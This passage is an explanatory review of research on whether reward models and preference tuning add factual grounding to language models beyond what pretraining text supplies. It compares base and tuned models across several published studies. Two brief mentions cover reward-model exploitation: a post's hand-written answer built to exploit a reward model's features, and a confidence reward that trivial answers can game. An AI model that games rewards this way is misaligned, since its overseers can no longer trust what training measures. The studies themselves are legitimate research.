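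Those ten models also differed in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical comparisons and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, they saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps. The gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing after the fourth copy. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data made the gap smaller, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Qwen2.5-3B still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after that many comparisons.

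The instruction-tuned versions had already been through some post-training, which might have caused the difference. The researchers also checked the probabilities that the base models assign to the same words and found the same pattern, so tuning didn't create the difference, though it may have added to it. Llama and Gemma also differ in size, vocabulary and architecture, so the difference between the base models isn't necessarily due to the text they were trained on.

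The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. They used the ratio of probabilities that DPO puts in place of the reward, which one can calculate for any two models, even if neither came from the other:

$$r_{1\to2}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

This is the reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. The log ratio exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever produce. A token whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ has a log ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.6 has a log ratio of only 1.8. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives 0.63 for the common token and almost nothing for the rare one. By this measure, the reward that would turn the instruction-tuned Gemma into the instruction-tuned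 Llama was highest for "Freedom", and "Love" came second to last, just ahead of a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

This design attributes any difference that survives training to the starting models. If a difference disappears, the comparisons must have had some effect. But if two reward models agree from the start, the design can't show why, because their starting models may have learned the same thing from similar text. This is probably true of most facts. For example, the training text of both Llama and Gemma includes many statements that Paris is the capital of France.

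The experiment shows that reward models inherit values, but it doesn't measure any kind of grounding, because whether love is greater than freedom isn't a question about the world. Researchers could adapt it by choosing statements on which two base models disagree and training both as reward models on comparisons that cover those topics. If both reward models then favored the true statements, the comparisons would have supplied the correction. The comparisons would have to come from people, not other language models.

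### Hiding or changing the question

A reward model that tracks facts has to use the question, because "Canberra" is a good answer when asked for Australia's capital and a bad one when asked for New Zealand's. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models use the question in mathematics. The models they tested estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so they learned from correctness labels rather than people's preferences.

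The researchers had language models write up to 32 solutions to each problem. They scored the solutions with the original problem in place, then again after removing the problem, swapping it for another one, or replacing its numbers with random ones. Removing the problem changed the scores least, and replacing its numbers changed them most, especially on grade-school word problems. Cutting out part of the solution while keeping the problem usually changed the scores more than removing the problem did.

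They also tested how well each reward model could pick the best of several solutions. The figures are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four sets of problems:

| Model writing the solutions, and reward model | One solution, no selection | Selection with the problem | Problem removed | Problem swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B; Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
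| Llama 3.2 1B; Llama 8B scoring whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B; Llama 8B scoring each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Reward models given solutions without the problem still achieved 71% to 81% of the usual improvement from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent and that the role of understanding the problem has been overstated.

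The last column is evidence against the stronger conclusion that the reward models ignore the problem, because swapping the problem eliminated the whole benefit of selection with Llama. A simpler explanation for the small effect of removing the problem is that solutions repeat much of it. For example, a solution that begins by calculating that Arnel shared 5 × 8 = 40 pencils with his friends already contains most of the information in the problem.

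Something similar seems to happen with human preferences. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted raters' choices from numerical summaries of the two answers. Adding the prompt didn't improve the predictions. The researchers suggest that an answer often implies the request, as when it begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000".

Hiding the question shows what a score depends on, but it doesn't show whether the model learned that dependence from text or from ratings. For that, one would have to make the same changes before and after training on ratings. It would also be better to change the question so that a different answer becomes correct. In this invented example, a reward model scores two answers to each of two questions:

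| Question | "Canberra" | "Wellington" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| What is the capital of New Zealand? | 1.2 | 1.6 |

"Canberra" leads by 1.5 points on the first question and trails by 0.4 on the second. The average of these leads, 0.55, is the advantage "Canberra" has regardless of the question. Half the difference between them, 0.95, is the part that depends on whether the answer fits the question. Tone and length can't account for that part, because both questions have the same two answers. The same calculation works on a base model's log probabilities. Since those have a different scale, comparing how often each model ranks both pairs correctly would be safer than comparing effect sizes.

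### Pairs that differ in a fact or in style

Researchers can also keep the question and edit the answer. Changing the distance to the Moon from 384,000 to 150,000 kilometers gives a pair that differs only in a fact, while rewriting the true answer in a more confident tone gives one that differs only in style. Ordinary tests on held-out comparisons can't show whether a reward model is responding to facts or to style. *RRM* (2024), a paper on making reward models more robust, gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the winning answers are the longer ones. A reward model could be right 80% of the time on this dataset just by counting tokens, but it would do no better than chance on pairs of equal length. The paper proves that ordinary training can't always distinguish whether length caused the raters' choices or was only correlated with the cause.

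Several benchmarks test reward models on questions with right answers. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) uses exam questions, math problems and programming tasks to measure how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. *RM-Bench* (2024) focuses on style and subtle differences in content. Reward models that do better on it also tend to pick better solutions to programming and math problems, so a weakness on this benchmark affects practical use.

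*RewardBench 2* (2025) has a section on factuality, one of the three areas where the best existing reward models struggle most, along with mathematics and following precise instructions. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 cases in six sections, and in all but one section, each case has one good answer and three bad ones. Scores are much lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because of the format. The original has two answers per case, so a reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly scores 80%. With three bad answers and independent errors, the same model would rank the good answer first only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the time, and guessing would do so 25% of the time.

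The answers in *RewardBench 2* come from several language models, so a true answer and a false one can also differ in length and tone. A low score on factuality could therefore mean that a reward model has not learned the facts, or that it has learned them but gives more weight to style. Testing it on pairs of answers that differ only in a single fact would distinguish these explanations.

Even perfect accuracy on such pairs wouldn't show where the knowledge came from, because the base model may already assign a lower probability to the false version. To estimate what the ratings added, researchers should subtract the base model's accuracy on the same pairs from the reward model's, then compare this gain with the gain from training on random labels. Pairs about events after the base model's training text was collected would make a stronger test, because raters may know about those events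 but the text doesn't mention them.

### Labels from the base model itself

Replacing human ratings with the base model's own judgments is a more direct way to find out what the ratings add. Those judgments are hard to get because a base model only continues text. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that is most coherent as a whole according to the base model.

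Suppose the model has to label four claims as true or false: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. One rule is that a claim and its reverse can't both be true. This leaves several possible sets of labels, and the method chooses between them by how well the base model can predict each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels $D$ is

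$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the base model's probability for label $y_i$ on claim $x_i$ given the other labeled claims, and $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions. Labeling honesty and correct code as the harmless options scores well. It would be just as consistent to choose lying and cheating instead, but that doesn't fit how people use the word "harmless", which the model learned from text.

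There are far too many sets of labels to try them all. The search starts with eight random labels and then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most likely and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Sometimes it also keeps a change that lowers the score, though less and less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the finished labels and compared them with copies trained on labels from other sources:

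| Task | Answer key or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Base model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a math problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% (key) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions) | 92.0% (key) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 68.0% |

Without any examples, the base models scored only 48% on the math solutions, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. The models already contained the relevant distinctions, but a plain request didn't elicit them. For TruthfulQA, the training text presumably contained both the misconceptions and people's corrections of them.

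On Alpaca, the base model's own labels worked better than human ones, but this doesn't mean that the model knew more than people did. Each human training label came from one person and included that person's taste and noise, while the test used the majority vote of four people. Label accuracy also isn't the only thing that matters. When Wen and colleagues randomly changed enough correct labels to match the accuracy of the model's own, models learned less from them than from the model's own labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's own labels fit its existing concepts better.

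The researchers then built reward models from two of Anthropic's base models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. When trained on 5,000 comparisons labeled by the base models themselves, the reward models had average accuracies on RewardBench of 69% for Haiku and 79% for Sonnet. Haiku did slightly better with these labels than with 5,000 high-quality human labels, while Sonnet did better on average with the human labels. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, one on chat and one on mathematics, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the one trained from Sonnet on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Human labels therefore helped the stronger model more, which is unexpected if ratings only fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Perhaps only Sonnet could learn the distinctions the raters made in the hard cases.

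Comparing the base model's labels with the human labels separates what the model can label for itself, which is attributed to text, from what only the human labels teach, which is attributed to ratings. The clearest example of the latter is artificial. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The base model's labels were no better than guesses, because nothing in text suggests that good poems mention the sun. For the same reason, the base model could not supply a fact that only the raters know, such as last week's bus fares.

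Even without human labels, people still chose the questions and wrote the task description. For the Claude models, the task was to judge which output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of methods like ICM, describes the search for labels as unsupervised but the whole process, including pre-training, as semi-supervised. These base models are also recent enough to carry traces of earlier ratings.

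### What a match with human labels shows

When a base model does as well as human labels, it is tempting to conclude that the labels contained no knowledge of the world. But two people can both know who governs South Africa, and the second tells us nothing new only because we have already asked the first. Write $W$ for a fact, $L$ for a rater's label and $B$ for the base model's own judgment. The labels are informative but redundant if

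$$I(W;L)>0\quad\text{and}\quad I(W;L\mid B)=0$$

The first quantity is how much information the label gives about the fact, and the second is how much it adds for someone who already knows the base model's judgment. If a yes-or-no fact is equally likely to be true or false, and the rater and the model are both always right, the first quantity is one bit and the second is zero.

Equal accuracy doesn't fully establish redundancy either. Suppose raters and the base model are each right on 80% of pairs. If they make the same mistakes, the ratings add no information. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs and are right on 94% of those, so using both gives more information than using either alone. Researchers can distinguish these cases by checking which pairs each gets wrong, or by training a reward model on both sets of labels. The poem experiment also shows that labels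 redundant on one task may be indispensable on another.

### Rewards from next-token probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that no new labels are needed at all, because every language model already contains a reward model. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from someone's behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. They treat the people who wrote the training text as experts pursuing an unknown reward, and show that ordinary next-token training already solves the resulting problem. The reward for choosing token $a_h$ after the text $s_h$ is

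$$\hat r(s_h,a_h)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+V(s_h)-V(s_{h+1})$$

$V$ is the reward that the model's own scores imply is still to come. When we add up the rewards for a whole answer, each $V$ cancels with the next one, leaving

$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

$V(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so this reward ranks answers by their probability under the model. Li and colleagues report that it can do better than reward models trained on human labels. They also prove that its preferences will be close to the experts' if the model's probabilities are accurate, but the guarantee weakens as answers get longer. The bound on the error is $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log probability. With $\alpha=1$ and an answer of 200 tokens, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing when $\varepsilon$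 is 0.01.

Another problem is that the experts include everyone who wrote the text, so a claim that appears often gets a high reward whether or not it is true. With $\alpha=\tau$, tuning on this reward squares the probabilities and then rescales them. If a true answer starts at 0.2 and a false one at 0.8, the true answer falls to $0.04/0.68$, or about 6%. Li and colleagues prove that tuning can reduce the errors that build up over a long answer, but this makes the model imitate its sources better without correcting the sources' mistakes. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a related weakness, which is that a reward for confidence favors the most predictable text, so a model can score well by writing trivial answers.

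The formula also covers a more promising version, in which the prompt contains a question, an answer and "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the probability of "Yes". A popular myth can be probable because people often quote it, but "Yes" is probable only if text usually treats the myth as correct. In both versions, the reward comes entirely from the language model. If that is a base model and the reward ranks factual pairs as well as a reward model trained on ratings does, the ratings weren't needed for that test.

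### Reading preferences from the data

None of these methods shows which qualities raters reward. Movva and colleagues tried to find out without choosing the qualities in advance. They turned each answer in a pair into a vector with a text-embedding model and subtracted one vector from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features, on these differences. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers dropped descriptions that didn't predict when the feature was active. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the raters' choices after controlling for length.

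| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in how often it wins |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |

Across seven datasets, these features improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a reward model trained from Llama 3.2 3B. The autoencoder was trained without the raters' choices, so the ratings supplied only the weights, as in the simplest kind of reward model. In one dataset, 60% of raters' written explanations for their choices mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

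The method also shows what a dataset could have measured. Raters in PRISM and in another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to talk about their values. PRISM's answers came from many models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they refused. Community Alignment's answers came from one model told to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. If two answers state the same facts, a model can't learn anything about those facts from a rater's choice between the answers.

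The table doesn't show that raters care about formatting and not about truth, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. They did so partly because correctness might dominate the choices there, and partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The third of the reward model's improvement that the features miss could include factual knowledge, or just more complicated matters of style. Other methods, such as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), summarize preference data as written rules, but a rule such as "prefer the accurate answer" wouldn't explain how raters knew which answer was accurate.

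*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same kind of autoencoder to a reward model with 7 billion parameters to find the features that raise or lower its score most. The post also presents a manually written answer that used these findings to exploit the reward model. A feature with a large effect on the score could still come from pre-training, in which case the ratings only connected it to the reward. Looking for the same feature in the base model would show whether it existed before training on the ratings.

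## Comparing released models before and after tuning

Many developers of open models publish both the base model and a tuned version, so anyone can run the same test on both. Any difference in the results reflects all of post-training at once, but a few developers also publish the model after each stage of tuning.

### Similarity judgments from 77 models

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared how 77 open models and people judge similarity. They chose 128 objects, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third. An algorithm then used the answers to make a map of each model's concepts, placing objects the model had judged similar close together in a 30-dimensional space. The human map comes from 4.7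 million judgments in which 12,340 people picked the odd one out of three objects.

The researchers rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, and scored the fit as

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared distances that remain between the two maps}}{\text{variation in the human map}}$$

A score of 0.4 means that the model's map accounts for 40% of the variation in the human map.

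Instruction-tuned models scored higher than the others, with a $t$ value of 5.11. The $t$ value is the average difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. Pre-training on images as well as text had no independent effect ($t=0.34$).

The models also differed in size, design and training data, so Studdiford and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression. This estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant, and allows each model family, such as Llama or Qwen, its own average. Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.13 and a standard error of 0.024. Wider networks and longer context windows also predicted maps closer to people's, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.05. Image pre-training now predicted a lower score (−0.102), but the sample contained few such models and the standard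 error was 0.052. In a repeat of the study with 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "love", instruction-tuned models were again closer to people.

A high score shows that a model arranges objects the way people do. The model could learn this arrangement from descriptions of objects such as lions and banjos, so the score doesn't directly demonstrate any of the five kinds of grounding. Still, if tuning did change the arrangement, it would have changed the model's concepts and not just how it responds.

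### Better concepts or better answers

The paper's ranking of all the models includes 18 pairs of a base model and its tuned version. The tuned version scored higher in 15 of them, and the average difference over all 18 was 0.14, close to the regression's estimate. The individual pairs are more revealing than the average:

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
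| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.369 | 0.433 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

The tuned Qwen and Gemma models in this table all score between 0.43 and 0.50, while their base versions range from 0.10 to 0.37 in no sensible order. The base version of Gemma 3 27B does slightly worse than one with 4 billion parameters and far worse than the older Gemma 2 27B. Some of the base models probably rarely answered the question properly. It seems less likely that their concepts differ so erratically and that tuning then brings them all to nearly the same place.

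The base models' prompt contained only the question, an instruction to respond with just the item's name, and the word "Answer:". A tuned model has seen thousands of such instructions, but a base model may continue with another question or pick an option arbitrarily.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model uses its concepts on a share $a$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. If its concepts agree with people on a share $p$ of questions, its answers will agree with people on a share

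$$\tfrac12+a\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

For example, suppose a model agrees with people on 80% of questions when it uses its concepts and on 50% when it guesses. A base model that uses its concepts 40% of the time then agrees with people on 62% of questions. If tuning raises that 40% to 90%, agreement rises to 77%, even though the concepts have not changed. More questions would help average out the guesses, but Studdiford and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 26,900 judgments per model, so 35,000 was only modestly above that minimum.

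Researchers could estimate $a$ by asking each question twice, reversing the two options the second time. If the model's concepts are stable and it otherwise guesses at random, its two answers match with probability $(1+a^2)/2$. The base model in the example would repeat its answer 58% of the time and the tuned one about 90% of the time. Correcting for guessing would give 80% agreement with people for both models. If a tuned model were still closer to people after this correction, that would be better evidence that its concepts had changed. The formula would need adjusting for a model that tends to pick whichever option comes first.

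Other results in the paper also suggest that a model's ability to answer prompts affects its score. Models' scores correlated at 0.68 with their scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and base models often scored lower than their results on a general reasoning benchmark would predict. A map made from FastText, a much smaller system that learns one vector per word from text, was notably close to the human one. FastText has no instruction tuning and never answers a prompt, so text alone must contain much of the structure in people's similarity judgments.

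Studdiford and colleagues used prompts instead of reading the models' internal vectors because there is no general way to tell which internal states hold the concepts in different models.

Comparing base models with "instruction-tuned" ones also can't isolate the effect of ratings, because the second group includes models such as OLMo 2 Instruct, which went through preference tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable answers as well.

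### Prompting the base model well

A fairer comparison would first show the base model how to answer. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) did this for general chat in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They were testing the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that tuning may mainly teach a model which format to use with users, out of those it already knows. Zhou and colleagues proposed it earlier that year in LIMA, a study in which they tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples and found that people often preferred its answers to ChatGPT's. LIMA used instruction tuning and no ratings, so it was at most indirect evidence about preference tuning.

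Lin and colleagues first compared Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been through RLHF, with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each point in an answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token that the chat model had produced. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". When the answer to a question was "Chihuahua", the base model also ranked that word first.

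These percentages make tuning look less important than it may be. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them could be the "cannot" that turns an answer into a refusal. The base model was also given the chat model's preceding words at each point, and those words had already established whether and how to answer. And most tokens in a factual sentence are grammar. In "The Moon is about 384,000 kilometers away", two models could produce the same tokens except for the number. To find out where the facts come from, one would have to count only the tokens that state a fact.

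The second experiment is more informative because the base model had to write the whole answer itself. Lin and colleagues gave it a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, containing a description of a helpful assistant and three questions with carefully styled answers. GPT-4 then scored the results from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including factual accuracy:

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Base, three examples | Tuned version |
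|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.50 | 4.29 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of the base Llama 2 7B by 1.02 points, even though the examples contain no answers to the test questions. The tuned model scored 1.12 points above the base model without examples, so comparing only those two would overstate the effect of tuning. Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B did better with the prompt than after tuning. In one case, the tuned Mistral model answered that Facebook had not changed its name, while the prompted base model gave the new name.

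The prompt contains information about what people like, because Lin and colleagues modeled its style on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, including the numbered lists that they attribute to human feedback. Their control therefore separates facts from style better than it separates the influence of text from the influence of people. GPT-4 may also have rated answers as more accurate when they merely sounded better, just as crowd workers overlooked errors in confident prose. People who checked a sample of GPT-4's explanations approved of 94.1% of them, but that doesn't rule out a bias that people share with GPT-4.

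The hypothesis is weaker outside ordinary chat. Lin and colleagues say that tuning may still be necessary for programming, mathematics and models that act as agents. They also cite experiments in which instruction tuning lowered the scores of a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. One instruction dataset reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, from 42.5% to 30.3%, and another reduced its score on a set of reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8. The model may have lost knowledge in these cases, or it may have learned a way of answering that doesn't suit the tests.

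Later experiments suggest that tuning can matter even when it changes very little. Morris and colleagues, for example, trained only 13 parameters. "Superficial" could mean that tuning changes few tokens, that it needs few examples, or that a prompt can replace it, and a model may meet only some of these conditions. None of these conditions is enough to show whether ratings add referential grounding, which, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, doesn't depend on the size of the change.

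Studdiford and colleagues' study could use the same control, with several solved similarity questions about objects outside the test placed before each new question. Besides showing the format, real answers might teach the model what kind of similarity people have in mind, for example that a lion goes with other animals and not with other yellow things. A second version with randomly chosen answers would show the format without this information. Tuned models should get the same prompts, because examples may help them too.

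### Separating the stages of tuning

Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does this for OLMo 2 and for Tulu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1. AMD does it for Instella. Studdiford and colleagues ran their similarity test on these copies.

Their table for the separate stages seems to contain a labeling error. It lists 0.358 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but their full ranking gives that score to the finished Tulu 3 model. It lists 0.424 for the last stage, but that is the score of a different model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table below uses the names in the full ranking, which has no score for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

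| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference tuning (DPO) | After training on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Tulu 3 8B | – | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

Instruction tuning raised the score by 0.10 on average, and preference tuning added another 0.04. Training on checkable answers barely changed the scores of two models and lowered the score of OLMo 2 7B by 0.116.

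We would expect the large rise after instruction tuning if tuning mainly teaches models to answer, because they first practice following instructions at this stage. The rise after preference tuning is harder to explain that way, since the models could already answer questions by then. But it ranges from 0.01 to 0.08, and each model went through each stage only once, so we can't tell how much of it is random variation between training runs. In OLMo 2 7B, practice on mathematics problems may have caused the fall by changing how the model responds to a request for a single word, and the fall probably isn't a loss of concepts. Reading a sample of the model's answers would show whether its responses changed in this way.

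These releases separate the tuning procedures, but they don't separate human judgments from those of other language models. The stages also always come in the same order. If preference tuning adds only 0.01 after instruction tuning, it might have added far more if applied directly to the base model, because the two stages may teach some of the same habits. Testing this would require running the stages in a different order or skipping one.

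### Knowledge of how common things are

How similar a lion is to a banjo has no correct answer apart from what people think. Population surveys provide a standard that depends more directly on the world. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from ten US datasets on subjects such as health, work, spending and crime. One question is whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B. The researchers take the probability the model assigns to each letter. If A has a probability of 0.01 and B has 0.03, they count this as a 25% chance of "yes" and compare it with the share of "yes" answers in the survey.

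The score for a task is

$$S=100\times\max\left(1-\frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\,0\right)$$

$D$ is the total difference between the estimated and true shares, averaged over the groups in the survey. For yes-or-no questions in the harder tasks, the baseline is either an even split or complete certainty in the more common answer, whichever is closer to the truth.

The models did badly. The best open model averaged 22 on the 75 tasks with one characteristic, such as age, and 17 on the 94 harder tasks, which combine two to five. When the researchers asked the models directly for a percentage, the best scores were 41 and 33. On 63 of the harder tasks, which they also gave to closed models, stating the national average for every group would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues note that with this as the baseline, every model would have scored close to zero.

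Plečko and colleagues then compared base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B on the harder tasks. On average, each tuned version did at least as well as its base version. Tuning raised scores on a number of individual tasks from zero, but it lowered scores on others, including some for DeepSeek and Gemma 3. They conclude that tuning doesn't substantially change performance. "Tuned" again covers different methods, including instruction tuning alone and instruction tuning followed by RLHF.

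Tuning seems to matter less here than in the similarity study, perhaps because of how the researchers scored the answers. They used only the ratio between the probabilities of the letters A and B, so they could score a base model even when it was more likely to continue with something else. This makes the test fairer to base models, but when both letters are unlikely, the ratio may reflect a bias toward one letter more than what the model has learned about teenagers. They averaged over different orders of the options to reduce this problem.

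The scoring can also hide changes. Suppose 10% of a group has diabetes. The better baseline is then complete certainty in "no", which has a total difference from the truth of 0.2. If tuning moves a model's estimate from 60% to 25%, the total difference falls from 1.0 to 0.3, but the score is zero both times because only estimates between 0% and 20% earn points. Comparing the differences themselves would show more of what tuning does.

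Training on more text didn't reliably help either. Plečko and colleagues sampled 2,500 people from each of two health surveys, had a model write a short story about each person, and trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories. Results improved on some of the simpler tasks and got worse on others. Neither model improved on any of the harder tasks when asked for percentages. The stories contained roughly the right proportions, but predicting their words didn't make the models state those proportions.

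### Higher accuracy with less variation

A model can become more accurate by always giving the most common answer, but its answers then no longer vary as people's do. Suppose 70% of people think a finch is more like a penguin than like a whale, and the other 30% disagree. A model that answers "penguin" 70% of the time and "whale" the rest reproduces this variation, and it agrees with a randomly chosen person $0.7^2+0.3^2$, or 58%, of the time. A model that always answers "penguin" agrees 70% of the time, so it seems more accurate, but it never gives the minority's answer.

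Preference tuning pushes a model in this direction, making its answers less varied even when the raters disagree as much as the population does. Under the ideal formula with $\tau=1$, tuning multiplies the odds of an answer by the odds that raters prefer it. If the model answers "penguin" 70% of the time and 70% of raters prefer that answer, the odds rise from 2.33 to $2.33^2$, or 5.44, and the model answers "penguin" 84% of the time. A second round of the same tuning would raise this to 93%.

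Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, measured this kind of variation. One task asked models which color they associate with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The researchers simulated 150 people per model, for instance by starting each question with a description of a different person, and collected two colors per word from each simulated person. If one person's two colors are much closer to each other than to another person's, people have stable associations of their own. If they are just as far apart, everyone may be drawing at random from the same set of associations.

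The researchers turned this comparison into a score. Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. For "optimism", people chose a wide range of colors, while the models chose only a handful. Preference-tuned models scored 0.495 lower than the others on average, a reliable difference but a small one compared with the human score. The models therefore probably lacked most of the variation seen in people before preference tuning.

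A second task asked which of two animals, or of two politicians, is more similar to a third. For each word, the researchers estimated the probability that a population has more than one concept of it. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probability by 0.079 on average, and the models, unlike people, didn't disagree more about politicians than about animals. Some model pairs went against the trend, notably the Gemma models at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random.

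Murthy and colleagues compared preference-tuned models mostly with instruction-tuned ones, so their study isolates the effect of preference tuning better than a comparison with base models would. But it shows little about the effect of human ratings, because in four of the five pairs the preferences came from another language model. The fifth pair was Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, but the researchers had to exclude base Llama 2 from both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers. No complete pair therefore supports their conclusion that human preferences also reduce variation. In some of the other pairs, such as Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr, developers tuned the two models separately from the same base, so their instruction tuning may also differ.

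A model's answers could easily become less varied while its similarity score improves. Studdiford and colleagues' human map combines the judgments of thousands of people, so a model that always gives the majority's answer may fit it better than a model whose answers vary as much as people's do.

Whether the lost variation matters for grounding depends on the question. If 10% of a base model's answers name the wrong capital of Australia, removing them makes the model more accurate about the world. No color is correct for "optimism", so reducing the answers to one color loses information about people but no fact about optimism. In a survey question, the variation shows how common each answer is in the population. A model that always answers that a randomly chosen person doesn't have diabetes will usually be right, but its answers no longer reflect how common diabetes is.

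### Sensory features and closed models

Some parts of a concept may be harder to learn from text than others. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from people and models for about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 raters. The ratings cover general features (such as how pleasant a thing is), how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much they use different parts of the body to act on it. Models resembled people most on the general features, less on the sensory ones and least on the motor ones. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on visual features.

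This last result seems to conflict with Studdiford and colleagues' finding that image pre-training made no difference. But they compared whole maps of objects, where an improvement in visual features alone could go unnoticed, and they had few models trained on images. Rating each feature separately is a more sensitive test of sensorimotor grounding.

According to PolyU (2025), the Hong Kong university where several of the researchers work, the models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. After whatever tuning they received, these models still rate sensory and motor features differently from people. We can't tell whether tuning narrowed or widened that gap, because OpenAI and Google haven't released base versions of GPT-4 or Gemini. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reviews earlier work and treats the gap as consistent with the models' lack of sensorimotor grounding. It also mentions a study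 in which training on a sample of such ratings considerably improved model ratings.

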